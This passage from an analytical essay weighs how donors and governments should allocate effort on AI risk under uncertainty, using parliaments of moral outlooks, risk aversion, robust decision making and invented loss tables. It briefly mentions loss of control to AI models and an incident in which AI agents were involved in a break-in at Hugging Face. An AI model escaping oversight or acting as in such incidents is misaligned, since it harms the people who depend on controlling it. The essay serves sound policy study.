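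The researchers also varied the factual assumptions. One invented project, the Cassandra Fund, warns the public about existential threats to get safety laws passed. By default, its benefits if it succeeds are more than 1,000 times those of a tuberculosis project. It still did poorly under the weighted average, Nash bargaining and approval voting in a parliament where all outlooks had equal seats. When the researchers made its benefits ten times larger, it did well under the first two rules but not under approval voting. A larger future made no difference on an outlook that counts only existing people. But if the fund had a 10% chance of success and no chance of doing harm, it ranked first on about half the outlooks, even with fairly modest benefits.

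These results show that people who agree on how likely each moral view is can still disagree about the budget. A donor can't use them to judge whether AI work is better than bednets, because the projects are invented and the researchers chose the default sizes of their benefits to give intuitive rankings. Rethink Priorities has since used a more detailed model to recommend how donors should divide money among real funds. One reader of its announcement objected that half the research team had been strong advocates of animal welfare, while none seemed to have a special interest in global health. The objection matters because so many of the inputs are judgments, but it isn't evidence of a mistake.

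### Claims that cannot be added together

Some moral outlooks give a donor reason to rank AI work below other causes even if it would save more lives in expectation. Contractualists ask whether anyone affected by a policy could reasonably reject it, and many compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a summary of research by Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer argues that on this view the surest global health work comes first.

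Suppose $10 billion could lower everyone's risk of death by 1 in 2,000 through AI research, or lower it by 1 in 200 for 500 million children through malaria prevention. The research would save 4 million lives in expectation and the malaria programme would save 2.5 million. But each child has ten times as much to gain from the malaria programme as anyone has from the research, so a contractualist who compares claims one at a time should choose the malaria programme.

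A donor who buys bednets can be nearly certain that they will save some children, but she usually can't identify which ones. Favoring bednets over AI safety research is therefore not necessarily a preference for helping identifiable people, though people sometimes describe it that way. The research will probably save no one, because there will probably be no catastrophe for it to prevent. Contractualists disagree about whether near-certainty that someone will be saved matters in itself, or whether only each person's chance of benefiting matters.

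If only the chances matter, AI work could still come first, but only if it lowered each person's risk by more than 1 in 200. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies a reduction of about 1 in 10,000 for $10 billion. Contractualism is therefore a serious obstacle to the claim that AI risk should come before other causes. It is less of an obstacle to public spending on AI risk, since a citizen could reasonably object if her government refused to buy cheap protection against a danger that threatens everyone.

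### When caution counts against survival

Different kinds of risk aversion can favour different causes. A donor who most wants to avoid achieving nothing has reason to prefer bednets to AI research, while one who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world has reason to fund protection against catastrophe. In Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, one kind of risk aversion strengthened the case for helping insects, which may or may not be sentient, and two others weakened it. Campaigns against cages for hens did well under nearly every reasonable kind and degree of risk aversion that Rethink Priorities considered.

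The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that risk aversion can reverse the longtermist case, because humanity's survival is itself a gamble. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, so preventing extinction is good by this measure.

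A risk-averse rule developed by Lara Buchak starts with the worst outcome and gives the chance of something better less weight than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, survival is worth

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2.

Survival is now slightly worse than extinction. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) gives a reason to apply such a rule on behalf of future people. According to this argument, when our choices affect others, we should adopt their attitude to risk if we know it and otherwise be cautious. We don't know what attitude future people will have, so we should be cautious for them.

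With these numbers, the result holds only if the chance of a good future is below about 71%. The calculation also leaves out the people who would die in the extinction, so it doesn't affect a case based on their lives. Many readers will think a rule that can count humanity's survival as bad must be wrong.

Even someone who accepts the rule can have a strong reason to support AI safety research. If the research raises the chance of a good future from 70% to 71%, it adds 2 to the expected value of survival but 2.8 to its risk-averse value. A risk-averse longtermist should therefore care more than other longtermists about preventing a permanent AI tyranny, and less about merely keeping humanity alive.

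### Arbitrary weights and wasted money

Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing its worldviews, and a critic could call any weights it chooses arbitrary. Lloyd strengthens this objection with research showing that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered the reverse put four-fifths into stocks. A foundation that gave every worldview an equal share could make the same mistake of letting the number of options determine the split. Open Philanthropy focused on three worldviews in 2018 and now lists four, so equal shares would have fallen from a third to a quarter without any new argument against the original three.

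Weights based on credibility avoid this if a newly listed worldview takes its share from the worldview it used to be part of. They also limit the damage from a bad guess. If the foundation in the example halved A's weight and gave the other half to B and C in proportion to their weights, AI work's share would fall only from 70% to about 66%.

A portfolio is also wasteful by the standards of almost any single outlook. On A, spending 30% of the budget on health loses about 30% of the good the foundation could do. On C, the same split loses 70%. This objection is decisive for someone sure of one outlook, but anyone else has to weigh the loss against the risk of spending everything on an outlook that turns out to be wrong.

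Open Philanthropy suggested reducing the waste by imagining the worldviews as people who can make deals, so that those who care most about AI could give up money this year in return for more when better projects appear. It also saw a strong intuitive case for taking an exceptional opportunity on one worldview even if the average across worldviews favours another. Its example was a $1 million treatment for a rare disease that adds 2 million years of healthy life, 1,000 times as much per dollar as the usual health charity. If we value a hen at 0.5% of a human, campaigns against cages would still do more than twice as much good per dollar as the treatment. A donor who maximises the average would therefore turn down a treatment that a donor with a separate budget for human health would fund.

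### How the budget has grown

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The two main reasons given for the increase are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that new donors may soon enter the field. Neither is a claim about how much future people matter.

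Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, so its AI work did not grow at the expense of health (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It did this mainly because it expected more money from Good Ventures and other donors, and wanted to fund good programmes before that money arrived. Another reason was that it thought AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that there would be less need for health charities later.

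The two leaders who made the decision disagreed about whether worldview diversification was a further reason for it. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, thought GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants added some useful diversity. Otis Reid thought the organisation's comparison of cost-effectiveness already covered this. The growing budget makes such disagreements easier to tolerate, though Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says some choices between worldviews remain zero-sum. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) warns that future funding depends on extremely volatile assets. If that funding doesn't arrive, the organisation will have to decide more explicitly how much each worldview should get.

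Dividing resources works less well for deciding whether to delay AI. A foundation can spend 70% of its money on one cause and 30% on another, but a government can't stop AI development for citizens who fear it and continue it for those waiting for a cure. It could compromise on a short delay, but that might leave the risk almost unchanged, and some of the people waiting would die before the cure arrived.

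## Policies chosen to work across many futures

A government has to choose one AI policy for both citizens who expect superintelligence within a few years and citizens who think it will never come. If some policy would work acceptably in both cases, the government may not need to decide who is right. Planners already reason this way about droughts, which they can't predict but have to prepare for.

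*How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about the far future should choose policies that work across many futures. The author thinks expected-value calculations are good for comparing health charities backed by solid evidence, but are often the wrong tool when nobody knows the probabilities. According to the post, the best practice in finance since the 2008 crisis is to assume that any risk could happen, and to ask how much damage it would do and how exposed the business is. The author doesn't expect a change of method to weaken the case for reducing extreme risks much, since most approaches to deep uncertainty also encourage preventing them.

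### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making (RDM) around the year 2000. The usual way to analyse a decision is to predict the future and then find the best action. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as running this analysis backward. It has four steps:

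1. The people involved list their goals, their options and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They look for what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. They revise the options to deal with those failures, ask whether each revision is worth its cost, and repeat the process until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

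A water agency in Southern California used this method to check its 2005 plan, which relied on much more groundwater and recycled water and ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, and in about 120 of them the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. These failures happened only when three things went wrong together: less rain fell, less of it reached the underground reserves, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

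The agency could cut failures to about 30 just by checking every five years whether demand was outrunning supply, and responding if it was. It chose a version that also expanded recycling and water storage early, which cut them to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change supported this plan. They didn't have to change their minds, because much of it would take effect only if supply fell short.

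RDM can also show which assumption a decision depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that it would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain inputs and found that under almost any other assumption about those payments, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

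RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water, energy and coastal protection among the areas where the organisation uses RDM. AI is a harder case. Analysts understand fairly well how rainfall affects a reservoir, but have no comparable model of how an AI policy affects the chance of disaster. Companies and rival governments, unlike rivers, might also change their behaviour in response to the policy. Robust-decision arguments about AI therefore tend to rely on a few futures described in words.

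### Two routes to resilience

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply this kind of reasoning to competition between countries. They worry about an all-out race between states that believe the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can survive an attack is a less tempting target and has less reason to strike first out of fear.

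They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, because this keeps the most options open. Preparing loses the country little if AGI arrives late or its benefits spread slowly, and leaves it better able to cope if a rival develops AGI first.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's critique, summarises the case against sprinting for AGI. The sprint succeeds only if the United States gets there first, the advantages come quickly, rivals don't attack beforehand, the lead lasts and society copes with the disruption. Each condition may be plausible, but a strategy that needs all five is fragile. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about a third.

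The critique also argues that the Rideout strategy has fragile assumptions of its own. If AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, the leading country might pull so far ahead that no amount of resilience would let others catch up. The strategy also relies on spotting dangerous military uses of AI early enough to respond, though its authors doubt that anyone can reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI. These positions are consistent, since a new fleet of drones is easier to see than a new ability inside a model, but the strategy still assumes that the warning will come in time. China might also take American preparations for defence as preparations for war.

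The strategy also assumes that the danger comes from rival states. Protecting a data centre from foreign attack does little good if the threat is the model running inside it. So while the strategy is robust to many ways that a rivalry between states could unfold, it is less clearly robust to the loss of control that Carlsmith fears.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think fear of superintelligence is a poor basis for policy. To help society better absorb and recover from harm, they propose research on AI risks, early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They expect these measures to help even if their forecast is wrong.

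They are more cautious about some of their other proposals. Competition between developers and the open release of models would spread AI's benefits and let more people use it for defence, but could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Confining advanced AI to a few companies might be wise if superintelligence is coming, but otherwise it would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems that could all fail in the same way. People with opposed forecasts can therefore agree on a list of resilience measures, but the goal of resilience isn't enough to decide what to do about open models.

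Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) adds a reason that might appeal to people who mainly want their country to compete. Damaging AI accidents may become routine, so a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could end up ahead of the country that built it first. Jackson explores this with four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, all of which assume that advanced AI brings large benefits. A reader who expects small benefits or human extinction would want to add other futures.

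### Three policies in three futures

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) recommend starting with several "no-regret steps". Taken literally, these are steps that nobody could regret in any future. Few policies meet that standard, because most use resources that will have been wasted if the danger never appears.

Suppose a government is choosing between business as usual, a readiness programme (safety research, monitoring and emergency planning), and a long halt to AI development. It considers three futures: slow progress, fast progress where AI is easy to make safe, and fast progress where AI is hard to make safe. The losses below are invented.

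| Policy | Slow progress | Fast, safety easy | Fast, safety hard | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Readiness | 2 | 8 | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| Long halt | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 30 |

A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the policies would have in that future. If safety is hard, readiness loses 60 and the halt loses 35, so readiness has a regret of 25. If progress is slow, the halt loses 30 and business as usual loses nothing, so the halt has a regret of 30. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should choose readiness.

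Readiness comes out ahead only narrowly. If it lost 70 instead of 60 when safety is hard, its largest regret would be 35, and the halt's would be smaller.

The government could instead look for the policy that is acceptable in the most futures. If it accepts losses of up to 40, the halt is acceptable in all three futures and each of the other policies in only two. If it accepts losses of only up to 10, readiness is acceptable in two futures, business as usual in one and the halt in none. The choice between readiness and a halt therefore depends on how large a loss the government accepts.

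We can also work backward to find what someone would have to believe to prefer each policy on expected value. Readiness has a smaller expected loss than business as usual if the chance of fast progress is above about 6%. The halt beats readiness only if the chance that progress is fast and safety is hard is about half or more. People who put that chance anywhere between 5% and 45% can therefore agree on readiness without settling their differences. This matters because [estimates of the danger are so unreliable].

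An analyst using RDM would next try to improve on these three options. Readiness fails when safety is hard, so the analyst could add a halt that begins only if tests show that safety is hard. Suppose this policy loses 4, 10 and 40 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 5, far below the others, and it does as well as the halt at the threshold of 40 and as well as readiness at the threshold of 10. But if the warning comes too late, the policy might lose 60 in the last future, and the government would have done better with plain readiness.

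### Why settle for good enough

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a rule that RDM's developers often recommend, which is to choose an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Philosophers call this robust satisficing. It is appealing because the best policy under our favourite guess about the probabilities may be terrible under other guesses that the evidence doesn't rule out. We can't yet judge from experience whether the rule works for long-term policy, because we haven't seen the long-term results.

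They discuss the challenge that the rule may depend on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Counting futures amounts to treating them as equally likely. Suppose one policy is acceptable only if progress is slow, and another only if it is fast. With the three futures in the table, the second policy wins by two futures to one. If an analyst divides slow progress into four versions, the first policy wins by four to two, although nothing in the world has changed.

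Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer for cases where analysts compare sets of probabilities instead of single futures. If the evidence is too thin to make any one set correct, the share of sets that favour a policy isn't the probability that the policy is right. They aren't sure readers will find this persuasive, and they concede that the answer doesn't help when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

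The other challenge is to explain why we should look for a policy that is good enough on many assumptions rather than the one that is best on the most assumptions. Mogensen and Thorstad defend "good enough" by comparing each set of probabilities to a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, largely avoids this vote splitting. The problem is worse for policies than for politicians, because an analyst can divide any policy into as many versions as she likes.

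For the same reason, they reject regret as the measure of what is good enough. In the AI example, suppose someone proposes a permanent worldwide ban that would lose 90, 90 and 25. Because the ban loses only 25 when safety is hard, the regret of readiness in that future rises from 25 to 35, and the halt now has the smallest maximum regret. Adding a policy that is bad on almost any view has changed which of the others wins, which can't happen with a fixed threshold.

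Mogensen and Thorstad add that a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better than a measure of regret does. If Earth became uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, we would have nothing to regret, but it would still be a catastrophe.

Their defence shows that approval voting is better than choosing the most frequent winner, but, as they acknowledge, other voting methods might be better still. A fixed threshold also ignores how badly a policy fails. At a threshold of 10, the halt's loss of 35 counts the same as a loss of 100, which is hard to accept if 100 stands for human extinction.

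### When caution supports opposite policies

Maximin, another rule for deep uncertainty, selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original table, this favours the halt, since it never loses more than 35. Minimising regret favours readiness because it also counts what the halt loses in futures where it wasn't needed.

Under a typical precautionary rule, we should restrict an activity that threatens serious harm even before we have proof. Some versions require those who want to continue the activity to show that it is safe. Unlike maximin, such a rule starts by picking out one activity as the source of danger. It doesn't automatically compare that danger with the harm the restriction might do.

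This makes little difference when the precaution is harmless, such as wearing a seat belt, but it matters a great deal for AI because both going ahead and waiting could be disastrous. Applied to AI development, the precautionary rule requires us to stop until someone shows that the technology is safe. But a worldwide halt is also an untried activity that threatens serious harm, so the rule also forbids us to begin one until someone shows that the halt is safe. A halt might push development into secret military projects or require a system of control that becomes a tyranny, and [people would die waiting for cures].

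Maximin avoids this inconsistency, but the policy it selects depends on which disasters we list. Suppose we add a future in which a halt leads to a secret project and a loss of 110, while readiness loses no more than 60. Maximin now selects readiness, even if the new future has only a one-in-a-billion chance, because maximin doesn't take probability into account. We can keep such a remote possibility from deciding the matter only by leaving it off the list as too unlikely, which is a judgment about probability. And if a halt and a launch could each end in human extinction, maximin may not rank one above the other.

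### When safety work makes a later failure worse

Readiness wins in the original example partly because it reduces the loss in both futures with fast progress. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that safety work could instead increase the loss. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

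Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

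It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that the last step to perfect safety is the hardest, while causing harm takes no precision. Even if safety usually stays ahead, a single lapse could be disastrous, and the later it comes, the worse it will be.

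The more damage a delayed failure would do, the more likely safety work must be to prevent failure altogether. Suppose a failure now would kill 10,000 people, and safety work would either prevent failure altogether or delay it until it kills a million. The work lowers the expected number of deaths only if it has more than a 99% chance of preventing the failure. If the later failure would kill only 20,000, a 50% chance is enough to break even.

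Another reply is that we can soften the fall. Cappelen and his co-authors object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug when an AI is about to infect someone, only if the measures encourage faster AI development. But they warn that softening measures may make the time of failure less predictable, which can raise the expected damage. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average is still year 5, but the expected damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. They concede that some measures can do good even if they let AI become more powerful, just as handles fixed to the rock could both help a climber up and give her something to grab as she falls.

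The remaining replies concern more than the first failure. One is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final disaster, which Cappelen and his co-authors consider too speculative. Another is based on an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first attack would then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and his co-authors agree, but reply that AI may be different because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

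I think this is the point on which the whole argument turns.

If early failures don't make later ones rarer or milder, refusing safety measures adds a small disaster without preventing or reducing the large one. The break-in at Hugging Face gives their reply some support, because it did limited damage and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterward. But OpenAI learned from it by investigating what its agents had done, which is safety work.

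The argument therefore counts most against measures that hide small failures or make companies confident enough to release more powerful systems. For example, Binder's selfish developer launches as soon as a new safety technique makes the risk tolerable to the company. The argument is much weaker against monitoring, reporting incidents and preparing for emergencies, as long as these don't speed up development.

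Even a modest effect of this kind could change the government's decision, because readiness beats the halt only narrowly on regret. Any claim that safety work helps in every future must specify the work and how developers will respond to it.

### What has to go into the table

A government can use the table without agreeing on a probability of disaster or forecasting that superintelligence will arrive, but someone has to decide which futures to include. Without the two futures with fast progress, business as usual does best, because readiness costs 2 and achieves nothing. A sceptic who is certain that progress will be slow can therefore reject readiness without misunderstanding robustness. To accept readiness, she has to think fast progress is at least plausible enough to plan for. That is still a premise about probability, though a much weaker one than a high p(doom).

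Moral disagreements change the sizes of the losses. Someone who counts only people now alive, and expects superintelligence to give them very long lives, will think the loss from a halt when safety is easy is far more than 30. If it is 80, readiness ranks first on both regret and maximin. Someone who thinks the hard future threatens trillions of future lives might multiply every loss in the hard-future column by 1,000. The largest regret is then 25,000 for readiness and still 30 for the halt, so the halt does far better on regret.

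Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM's developers also want a robust strategy to do well under different measures of value. An analyst could therefore repeat the test with each set of losses. In this example, neither readiness nor the halt is best on both moral views, but readiness has a smaller maximum regret than business as usual on both, so the case for some preparation is more robust than the case for or against a halt.

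That case still depends on tractability. If the readiness programme cost 2 and prevented no harm, its losses in the three futures would be 2, 42 and 102, each 2 more than under business as usual.
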